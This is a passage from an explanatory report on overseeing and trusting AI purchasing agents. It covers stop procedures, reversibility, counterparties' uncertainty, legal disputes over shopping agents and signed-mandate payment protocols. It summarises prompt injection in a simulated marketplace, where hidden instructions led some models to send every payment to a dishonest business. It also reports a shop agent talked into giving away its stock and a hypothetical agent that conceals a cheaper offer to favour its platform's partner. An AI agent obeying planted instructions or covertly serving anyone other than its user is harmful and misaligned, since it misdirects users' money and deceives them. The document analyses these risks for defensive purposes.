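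In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. However, a customer may have people review the work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

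The 0.8% figure is reassuring mainly for software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. At the wholesaler, at least 1,000 of the 7,000 monthly tool calls, or 14%, send an order to a supplier, and the order may already have gone by the time a buyer notices something odd.

A wholesaler can give the person monitoring its purchasing agent more time to stop an order by having the purchasing system hold each order for an hour before sending it. During that hour, she can cancel the order without involving the supplier. If the wholesaler has six days of detergent in stock, an hour's delay adds almost no risk of running out. Urgent orders could skip the delay and go to a buyer for approval instead.

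Later data add some detail but don't settle the question. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups design studies of its usage records, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted. The other two groups, from Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, had only early results when Anthropic described the programme.

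The outside researchers chose their own questions and could publish results that embarrassed Anthropic, so their work is more independent than the February study. However, they saw only categories and percentages that Claude had produced. The Stanford findings cover how people divide the work but don't measure how often they catch an agent's mistake.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million in 2012 because its staff couldn't stop a faulty program in time. The program was far simpler than an AI agent. This account of the loss comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

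In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

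From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After that, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit didn't trigger an automatic block, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit.

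Knight's attempt to repair the fault made it worse. The firm had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

A purchasing agent that places 50 orders a day gives people far more time to react than Knight had. The wholesaler's daily cap actually blocks orders, which Knight's $2 million limit did not. But the wholesaler could easily repeat two of Knight's other mistakes by sending alarms to a mailbox nobody reads and by letting staff diagnose a fault while the agent keeps buying. It should name someone on each shift who may stop the agent without asking a manager, and make clear that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

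### Stopping the agent in order

The firm should write down the steps before it needs them:

1. **Halt new actions.** The harness stops carrying out the model's requests, and the purchasing system rejects anything from the agent's account. A message telling the agent to stop is only an instruction, which the model might misread or never receive.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Someone cancels every key, password and open login that the agent could use. This is much easier if the agent has its own credentials. If it shares the buyers' password, cancelling it also locks out the people who have to take over.
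3. **Deal with orders in progress.** A buyer lists every open order from the purchasing system, not from the agent's own notes, and decides which to complete, hold or cancel.
4. **Notify counterparties.** The firm tells suppliers which orders are in doubt, that the agent no longer acts for it, and whom to call instead. Suppliers that are about to ship come first.
5. **Restore or compensate.** The firm reverses what it can and settles the rest.

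Halting the agent comes first because it prevents further damage, even when nobody knows the cause. Revoking its credentials also blocks actions that bypass the harness. Two people can then work on open orders and supplier calls at the same time, since an hour's delay may determine whether a lorry leaves.

Stopping an agent can do harm if it leaves work half finished. Suppose the agent is stopped after ordering 60 cartons of detergent from the regular supplier but before ordering the other 140. The wholesaler would have about ten days' stock, and the slower supplier needs nine days to deliver, so the buyer would have to place the second order almost immediately or find another source. That's why the third step starts from a complete list of orders, including those that look harmless.

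Staff should save the logs, the instructions and the agent's memory before anyone changes them. Restarting the agent with a new prompt might make the fault disappear without revealing what caused it.

### What the firm can undo

Some actions leave no trace once the firm reverses them. For others, it can only try to make up for the consequences:

| What the agent did | What the firm can do | What may remain |
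|---|---|---|
| Recorded 900 cartons in stock instead of 90 | Restore the correct figure | Decisions that relied on the wrong figure |
| Placed an order that is still on hold | Delete it | Nothing |
| Sent an order that the supplier hasn't shipped | Ask the supplier to cancel | A fee, or a refusal |
| Paid an invoice twice | Ask for a refund or credit | A loss, if the supplier refuses or goes bankrupt |
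| Accepted a twelve-month contract | Negotiate a way out | A payment, or a year of unwanted goods |
| Emailed one supplier's prices to another | Apologise | The other supplier still knows the prices |

Database changes are the easiest to undo, but only with a backup that the agent can't reach. PocketOS had no such backup. A full restore can also erase valid data. If the wholesaler restored last night's copy of its stock database, it would lose the records of today's real sales along with the agent's mistake. A log that contains the old value of every figure the agent changed lets staff correct only those figures.

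Reversing a payment or a contract requires the agreement of someone outside the firm. The firm can therefore reduce its losses by keeping actions reversible for longer. It can hold orders, wait a day between approving and sending payments, or agree cancellation terms with regular suppliers in advance. According to Cybersecurity Dive, ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with partner agencies abroad, tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

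### What late discovery costs the wholesaler

Under the daily cap of $150,000, a fault can lead to at most $150,000 of bad orders if the firm discovers it after one day, or $750,000 after five days. The loss is usually smaller because some orders are recoverable.

Suppose the firm can cancel $60,000 of the latest day's orders for free because those goods haven't left the suppliers. On older orders, it loses 30% of the value to return fees, transport and selling stock at a discount.

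| Found after | Maximum exposure | Cancelled free of charge | Loss on the rest at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $150,000 | $60,000 | $27,000 |
| Five days | $750,000 | $60,000 | $207,000 |

The exposure is five times as large after five days as after one, but the loss is almost eight times as large because most of the goods have shipped by then. Under these assumptions, finding the fault four days sooner saves $180,000. Halving the cap to $75,000 would save less, and it would stop the agent every normal day because the agent normally spends about $100,000 a day.

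The calculation assumes a fault that pushes spending up to the cap. Small overpayments never reach the cap, so the firm should work out separately how long each kind of fault could go unnoticed.

### Taking the work back

After an agent is stopped, somebody has to do its work. Suppose a purchasing agent places 50 orders a day, of which 40 are routine and would take a buyer ten minutes each, while the other ten would take half an hour each. All 50 would take nearly 12 hours. One buyer working eight hours a day would fall behind by about 16 orders a day, and almost 80 would be waiting after five working days. If a workflow engine can still place the routine orders, the buyer needs only five hours a day for the rest.

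These times apply only if she still knows how to do the work. A buyer who hasn't negotiated with a supplier for two years may need longer and get worse prices.

The evidence that agents cause such a loss of skill in purchasing is thin. Bader's warning about buyers who mostly approve proposals is a prediction. Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary, says organisations should train users well enough to retain foundational skills, but it doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. The Stanford group's study of Claude conversations is slightly more relevant. It found that even people who direct the work vary in how much they understand and learn from what Claude produces.

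There is better evidence that people get less practice at correcting agents. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That is good news about the agent, but it also means that staff did less correcting. It is unknown whether they became worse at it.

The wholesaler can test its own staff without waiting for better research. Once a quarter, it could switch the agent off for a day without warning and have the buyers run purchasing. It would record how long the stop took, how many orders went out late, and how the prices compared with the agent's. A single day won't reveal every lost skill, because it may not include a difficult negotiation. The buyers should therefore also practise on old cases, such as last year's supplier dispute.

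The drill also tests the backup software. In 2005, Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted filled orders and never retested the function, so when Power Peg ran by accident seven years later, it kept sending orders after it should have stopped. A workflow engine that has stood idle since the agent took over may likewise contain old prices, closed accounts and suppliers that no longer exist. If the buyers and the engine can't process a normal day's orders together, the wholesaler should fix that before giving the agent a higher limit.

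## Why counterparties find agents hard to deal with

On Monday the regular supplier receives the purchasing agent's order for 60 cartons of detergent, worth $690. The wholesaler usually buys 200 cartons at $10 each, worth $2,000. The agent bought just enough to keep the shelves full until a cheaper delivery arrives, but the supplier's sales manager doesn't know that. She might guess that the wholesaler is short of cash, that it is moving to a competitor, or that somebody mistyped the quantity. If she had known the reason, she might have offered the old price and kept the whole order.

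The supplier is the counterparty, meaning the person, firm or other agent on the opposite side of a transaction. The wholesaler can look up its agent's instructions, limits and logs, but the supplier's sales manager can see only the order.

### What the supplier cannot tell

| Question | With a human buyer | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a person or a machine? | One phone call usually settles it | An agent's email can look just like a buyer's |
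| Whom does it act for? | The supplier has met her or can ring her office | The order shows a company name and an address, and a fraudster can copy both |
| What may it agree to? | Her job title gives a rough idea, and she says when she has to ask her manager | The limits are in the wholesaler's software |
| What is it trying to achieve? | She often explains, or lets it slip | The goal is in instructions the supplier never sees |
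| Will it behave the same next week? | Mostly, and the supplier hears if she leaves | A new instruction or model can change its behaviour overnight |
| Whom can the supplier call? | Her, and then her manager | Perhaps nobody, if the agent also answers the mailbox |

Whether the buyer is a machine matters most when an order looks wrong. Suppose an agent orders 400 cartons because of a faulty stock figure, and the supplier's sales manager writes back to ask whether that is right. A human buyer would probably check the warehouse or at least look at the number again. The agent may consult the same faulty figure and confirm the order. The sales manager's sensible precaution would then leave her more confident in the order than she should be.

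Uncertainty about an agent's authority can cost a supplier money before any dispute begins. If she offers a wholesaler a twelve-month contract and its agent replies that the wholesaler would be happy to proceed, she may reserve production for it. But the wholesaler may have intended that only its head of purchasing could sign such a contract. The law might or might not hold the wholesaler to it, but she has to decide about production this week.

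### How people settle these questions with each other

Sellers have long dealt with representatives whose instructions they can't read. They rely on reputation, repeated dealing, and their sense of the representative's intentions and fear of punishment. All four are weaker when the representative is software that its owner can copy, update or replace without telling anyone.

A human buyer who breaks her promises gets a bad reputation in the trade that follows her to her next job. An agent's reputation is much easier to discard, since a dishonest firm can run the same software under a new name the same day. An agent's good record is also less informative than a person's. Two wholesalers may use the same model with different instructions, so a supplier's experience with one agent may not apply to the other. The wholesaler still has a reputation to lose, which helps a supplier that knows the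 firm and is sure the agent belongs to it.

A supplier can use a buyer's past orders to judge how likely future ones are to cause a dispute. If 50 orders in a row go through without a dispute, and nothing about the buyer changes, the supplier can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such orders would lead to one. But an agent may well have changed since those orders. After a model update like the one that shifted purchases in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, the 50 orders are weak evidence about the next one, and the supplier probably doesn't know about the update.

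Repeated dealing also gives people a reason to behave well. A buyer who may need a favour in December doesn't haggle over every late delivery. An agent takes past and future favours into account only if they are in its instructions or memory.

A pause or a change of tone gives a seller some evidence of a human buyer's intentions, though people read such cues less reliably than many believe. An agent's email can be equally fluent and polite whether the agent has checked the stock or invented the figure. A seller who is used to judging buyers by their manner may trust such an email too much.

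Finally, Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that a human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the third party for the loss, so she has a reason not to overstate that authority. With an AI agent, the threat of a lawsuit can deter only the firm behind it, and only if the third party can find out which firm that is.

Some agents are easy to exploit. Reporters persuaded Anthropic's shop agent to give away its entire stock. A supplier could exploit a wholesaler's purchasing agent in the same way, for example if the agent accepts any price labelled as a limited offer. But the wholesaler may eventually notice and contest the invoices, so the supplier can't depend on the deal.

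### Loyalty and third parties

Riedl and Desai, of Georgia Tech, trace part of the problem to how computer scientists define agents. The usual definition involves two parties, the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective. Agency law also covers the third party with whom the agent deals. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have therefore given too little thought to loyalty and the position of third parties, which are central to agency law.

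The law encourages human agents to disclose whom they represent. If an agent with authority names her principal, the contract is between the principal and the third party and does not bind her. If she conceals that she has a principal, the third party can sue her for payment. If the agent is software and its principal is undisclosed, an unpaid supplier would have to find its deployer or developer, which is hard without that disclosure.

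Restaurants already deal with programs that book tables and resell the reservations. If the buyer doesn't turn up, the restaurant has an empty table and often no card to charge. A restaurant might want to refuse such programs but accept an agent that books for a regular customer. It can't tell the two apart unless the agent discloses whom it represents.

Riedl and Desai illustrate the problem of loyalty with a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has an arrangement with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and never learns about the cheaper offer. The seller who offered $425 loses the sale despite having the better price, and may respond by lowering its price even though that wasn't why it lost.

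A platform can produce this result through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Specification, which Riedl and Desai examined, platform and developer instructions took priority over the user's. AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An agent could meet all three standards, as developers usually interpret them, and still favour the wrong seller or fail to disclose its principal. Riedl and Desai propose that developers add loyalty and disclosure to this training.

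Better training would make honest firms' agents easier to deal with. It would help the sales manager less against a dishonest firm, which can use a model without such training or tell its agent to conceal its principal. She also couldn't tell which kind of agent had written to her.

### Markets in which agents deal with each other

The sales manager may soon have her own agent to answer the wholesaler's purchasing agent, which could benefit both firms. Her agent could mention an unlisted discount on part-pallets, and the purchasing agent could ask 20 questions without taking up anyone's morning.

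*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a market works, using a simulation built at Microsoft. Some agents represented customers and others represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay.

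Each purchase's score is *U = V × F − P*. *V* is the order's value to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price paid. For a meal that costs $20 on average, *V* is $40. An agent that buys it for $18 with everything the customer wanted scores 22, and one that pays the same but forgets the outdoor seating the customer asked for scores −18.

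When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total benefit to customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and a longer list of results made their choices worse still. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

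The most worrying result for a supplier is that agents strongly favored the proposal that arrived first. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. In the least extreme case, GPT-4.1 in the contractor market chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. By contrast, a business's position in the search results barely affected the leading models' choices.

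If purchasing agents behave like this, the sales manager would gain more by answering within seconds than by cutting her price. The wholesaler's agent compared three quotes for the detergent, and a deployer can require such comparisons. But the sales manager can't see which deployers do, and a supplier that takes an hour to prepare a careful quote may lose to a faster one without learning why.

She could also lose business to a dishonest competitor. Some businesses in the simulation advertised fake awards or reviews, made alarming claims about competitors, or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models often followed the hidden instructions and sent every payment to the dishonest business. An honest competitor would see its orders stop without knowing why.

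The customers and businesses were synthetic, and the models date from 2025, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents. The market was also static. Agents couldn't learn from earlier deals, so reputation and repeated dealing could have no effect. The simulation put agents on both sides, but it mainly measured the benefit to customers, not how far a business could rely on the agent that contacted it. It therefore only partly fills the gap that Riedl and Desai identified.

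### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Some counterparties refuse to deal with agents at all. Amazon has gone to court over Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), explains how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots of the pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

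The dispute centres on the user-agent string, a short text that identifies visiting software to a website. Perplexity decided not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. Amazon could have used such a string to block the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser.

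Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

Judge Maxine Chesney had indicated that the decision was close, but on 9 March 2026 she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She also cited the many hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. The appeals court put her order on hold later that month.

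On 4 August it overturned the order. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges decided that the user does the accessing, with the Assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using a browser. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered this harm rather abstract. They also found the evidence of security risks limited.

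The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" under the two hacking laws, on the facts before the court. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, or on new evidence that it controls the Assistant more closely. They added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

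By then Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, as *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September. Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. By late September, Amazon had lost its injunction against another shopping agent and was using its conditions of use to keep Muse out.

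### The Doubao phone

Chinese app companies reacted even faster to an agent from ByteDance, the developer of TikTok. ZTE's Nubia M153 phone went on sale on 1 December 2025 with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into its operating system. The assistant can see everything on the screen and tap buttons as the owner would.

Within two days, users reported that the messaging app WeChat had logged them out because of an "abnormality in the login environment". Yicai's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that the apps of two large banks told users to disable the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and payment app Alipay also restricted the phone. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the phone (Caixin Global, 2025).

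*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes the arguments on both sides. The banks couldn't distinguish the agent's taps from the owner's, which created openings for fraud. One user found that a bank balance shown on the phone was also visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. Defenders of the phone replied that the companies behind the apps were protecting their control over traffic and data. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

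ByteDance has since limited what the assistant can do in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). Sacks' industry contacts said Chinese regulators were watching the phone in use before deciding whether to intervene. As of March 2026, Sacks found no consensus in China on whether the dispute was mainly about security or commercial power.

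### Security or self-protection

Both motives are probably real. A bank that can't tell a customer from a program will find it harder to investigate a disputed transfer, and a shop has similar trouble when a customer denies placing an order. But an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product also skips the advertisements and recommendations that a shop profits from. Amazon complains that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its pages. It also has its own shopping tools, including Rufus, an assistant that recommends products and manages customers' carts (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

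One way to tell a concern for security from a wish to control traffic is to ask whether a company would accept an agent that had fixed the security problems. Alipay lets agents in through its own portal, where it can set the terms, which is consistent with both motives. Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and says they should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to participate. On that view, Amazon could turn away an agent that identified itself and never stored a password.

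This gives developers a reason to hide their agents. Perplexity could have met Amazon's demand for openness by sending a different user-agent string, but Amazon would then have blocked the Assistant. If shops refuse every agent that identifies itself, most of the agents that still get in will be unidentified, and the shops will know even less about their visitors.

Amazon's case for requiring agents to identify themselves seems stronger than its case for excluding them. An honest agent loses little by identifying itself if the shop then deals with it, and the shop learns what placed a disputed order. A blanket refusal prevents customers from delegating their shopping, even when they would accept the risk. But a supplier with three staff may have no practical way to check agents and may reasonably refuse them all.

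The wholesaler should find out its suppliers' policies on agents in advance. Its detergent supplier might take orders only through a website whose terms prohibit agents. If the supplier blocks the account when six days' stock is left, a buyer has to sort out the dispute while looking for detergent elsewhere.

### How much of this is new

A sceptic could reply that the sales manager has never known what goes on inside the wholesaler's office. Buyers leave without warning, and coded workflows have sent orders without human involvement for years. She has managed by checking a customer's credit and requiring purchase orders.

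Riedl and Desai make a version of this argument themselves. Online sellers usually require a card or account, so a bank either vouches for the buyer or declines the sale. Agents will mostly buy through APIs, interfaces that let programs exchange data, which can require proof of identity and ability to pay. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the bank can often reverse the payment through a chargeback. Riedl and Desai consider current practices robust against many of the mistakes people fear.

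This argument is persuasive for a consumer who buys a book with a credit card, but less so for a supplier that ships goods first and invoices later, because no bank backs the order. A chargeback also protects the buyer at the seller's expense. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that problems can arise when an agent negotiates or makes promises before any such check. The detergent supplier's twelve-month contract would be an example.

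Agents can also be both unpredictable and hard to question, two problems that used to come separately. A human buyer is unpredictable, but the supplier's sales manager can question her, and she will remember her answer. A workflow is predictable, even though the sales manager can't ask it for an explanation. An agent can negotiate as flexibly as the buyer, yet the supplier may have no more insight into it than into the workflow.

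Agents used by different customers can also change all at once. Suppose a supplier has 40 customers, and each customer's buyer stays four years on average. The supplier has to get to know about ten new buyers a year, usually one at a time. If half the customers used agents built on the same model, one update could change how 20 buyers behave on the same day.

A supplier knows a long-standing customer's address, its payment record and probably its head of purchasing, whom it can ask about a strange order. The supplier's position is much weaker with a new customer. On a $2,000 order with a 10% margin, it earns $200 if the customer pays and loses $1,800 in goods and other costs if the customer doesn't, so the sale is worthwhile only if the chance of non-payment is below 10%. Fraudsters have always been able to write a convincing order, but an agent can send one to hundreds of suppliers in a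 morning and answer all their questions.

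## Giving counterparties something they can verify

A supplier that receives an order from a stranger's agent can look the company up in a register, but the entry won't show whether the agent really works for that company. Several groups are building digital credentials that would. The credentials answer different questions, and each depends on somebody the supplier has to trust:

| The supplier's question | What answers it | Whom the supplier has to trust |
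|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind this agent? | Identity binding | Whoever confirmed the identity |
| How does it behave? | Certification | Whoever tested the agent |
| Which agent is this? | An agent identifier, which can carry the other two | Whoever issued the identifier |
| May it buy this, for this much? | A signed mandate | Whoever signed it |

All of these can use digital signatures. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software uses the secret key to compute a signature from a document, and anybody can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If someone changes $500 to $5,000, the check fails. The US standards institute NIST issued a Digital Signature Standard in 2023 and revised its guidelines on digital identity in 2025. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites both. These documents cover how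 to sign something and how to check who holds a key, but not what an agent's credential should contain.

### Who stands behind an agent, and how it behaves

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines identity binding as confirming the identity of a person or company, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the wholesaler's name and reveal it only if an invoice goes unpaid, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

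Certification covers the agent's properties and behaviour. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how it handles confidential data, or how much it may do without human review. Chan and colleagues warn that a certificate should contain only claims that somebody can establish. For the purchasing agent, an auditor could certify that a person reviews every twelve-month contract, but not that the agent will never order too much.

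A certificate is also only as reliable as its certifier. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites and claimed to verify their policies, but often carried out no checks. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Dishonest sites have more to gain from a seal, so a careless certifier may attract more of them.

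Even an accurate certificate can become outdated as soon as the deployer changes the model. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that someone can register an agent properly, build a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. They propose adding two fingerprints to the agent's identity, one computed from the model and one from the agent's behaviour over time, so that a swap would show up as a mismatch. But an honest update also changes an agent's behaviour, so a supplier that stopped trading at every mismatch would lose good customers too.

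An agent identifier is a unique label for one agent instance, meaning a running copy with its own user, tools and memory. Two wholesalers' agents would have different identifiers even if they ran on the same model. The identifier can carry the agent's certificates and link it to a company. If the agent creates helpers to collect quotes, an identifier can also connect their actions to the original agent. An identifier is useful only if other firms recognise it, which is why much of the work since 2025 has gone into shared standards.

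### How a signed mandate works

The supplier may know that an agent belongs to the wholesaler but not whether the agent is allowed to place this order. The supplier can check the order against a mandate, a signed statement of what the principal allows the agent to buy and for how much. The best-documented mandate system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent itself as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code, not a language model, to carry out every check.

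Suppose the wholesaler wants 200 cartons of detergent, will pay by company card and won't be watching when the agent buys them. The process goes like this:

1. **The agent drafts two open mandates.** The checkout mandate lists the permitted sellers and items. The payment mandate sets the budget, here $5,000, and the card to use.
2. **A buyer signs them.** She reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent that copies them can't use them.
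3. **The supplier signs the order.** Once the agent has chosen the goods, the supplier signs a list of the items and prices, which commits it to fulfil the order.
4. **The agent closes the mandates.** It signs a second pair for this exact order. Both contain a hash of the supplier's list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. The agent therefore can't get approval for one order and use it to pay for another.
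5. **The credential provider checks the payment.** This is the bank or wallet company that supplies the card details. If the payment is within the budget, it issues a token for that purchase.
6. **The supplier checks the order.** Its software compares the goods with the checkout mandate. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the same order, and both send back signed receipts.

If the buyer is present for the purchase, she can skip the open mandates and sign the final order herself. A supplier without its own programmers can have its payment processor do the checking.

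### An $8,000 order against a $5,000 limit

Because of a faulty stock figure, the agent now tries to buy 800 cartons at $10 each. The $8,000 order exceeds the mandate's $5,000 limit and must fail, but it matters who stops it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* puts the budget in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider and not to the seller. The credential provider refuses to issue a token, and without one the supplier doesn't ship.

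The detergent supplier normally ships first and sends an invoice later, so there may be no credential provider to refuse. To check the amount itself, the supplier needs to see the limit in the checkout mandate. The specification defines only two kinds of limit for that mandate, on sellers and on items, but allows firms to add others. If the wholesaler and its suppliers agreed on a limit for the order total, the exchange would look like this:

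| Check | Mandate | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this supplier on the list? | Yes | The regular supplier | Pass |
| Is the product on the list? | Dishwasher detergent | Dishwasher detergent | Pass |
| Is the total within the limit? | $5,000 | $8,000 | Fail |

The supplier's software would refuse the order and return a signed receipt identifying the error. It could also ask for a person to approve this exact order. The head of purchasing would then either sign for $8,000 or discover that the warehouse is full. The wholesaler's own purchasing system should have blocked the order anyway, but the supplier can't inspect that system, whereas it can read a mandate.

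The standard limit on items requires the quantity in the order to match the mandate exactly, and the agent can't spread one mandate over several orders. A mandate for 200 cartons would therefore have ruled out the agent's split between two suppliers, unless somebody had signed a separate mandate for each part beforehand.

### What a valid mandate leaves open

A mandate proves that the agent had permission to make a purchase, but not that the purchase was sensible. For example, the agent could order 400 cartons at $9.90 each when the wholesaler already has 900. The $3,960 order can have valid signatures and be within every limit, so the supplier ships cartons that nobody needs.

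A signed mandate doesn't prove that the person who signed it paid attention. The agent drafts the mandate, and the buyer may approve it as quickly as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. In one variant of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the buyer's. The supplier then has to trust that the company obtained the buyer's consent.

Limits that cover several purchases are harder to check. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit the limit and the fourth exceeds it, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. A single shop can't see the total if the agent also buys elsewhere. AP2 prohibits an agent from reusing a mandate unless the earlier attempt was rejected, but a dishonest agent could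 ignore this rule. A reliable check needs a shared record of earlier purchases.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what each party saw and approved, but AP2 doesn't specify who should bear the loss. It also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another, so a wholesaler whose agent hires a specialist buying agent can't yet rely on the protocol to connect the two.

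### How far the standards have come

Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that communicates what a user has authorised, and Verifiable Intent as the evidence that banks, card networks and shops can check for themselves. FIDO's working groups are developing both into standards.

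The card industry is at an earlier stage with purchases that continue over time. On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind payment card standards, published a draft framework and asked for comments by the end of the month. The framework proposes "Intent Services", through which authorised firms could register a consumer's instructions, look them up and track their status. This could supply the shared record that the grocery example needs. EMVCo is only considering work on "Know Your Agent" checks and on a marker to identify card payments made by agents. On 2 October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) described the framework as still in development.

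Agents are already paying by card. Visa announced live agent transactions in July, according to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk on payments for Nordic merchants. A supplier may have to support several systems. PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). A week later, it reported that eight companies, including Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, were developing another open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses (*Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are trying to make their protocols work together, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026).

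Most of these systems cover an agent's permission to pay, and most of that work concerns consumers paying by card rather than wholesalers paying invoices. A supplier has far fewer ways to check how an agent behaves. For now, the detergent supplier would probably learn more from the wholesaler's payment record than from any of these credentials.

### Counting agents

An identifier names one agent, but it isn't always clear what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wireless network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility. The original and its copies might count as 18 agents, one agent with 18 parts,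 or parts of something larger.

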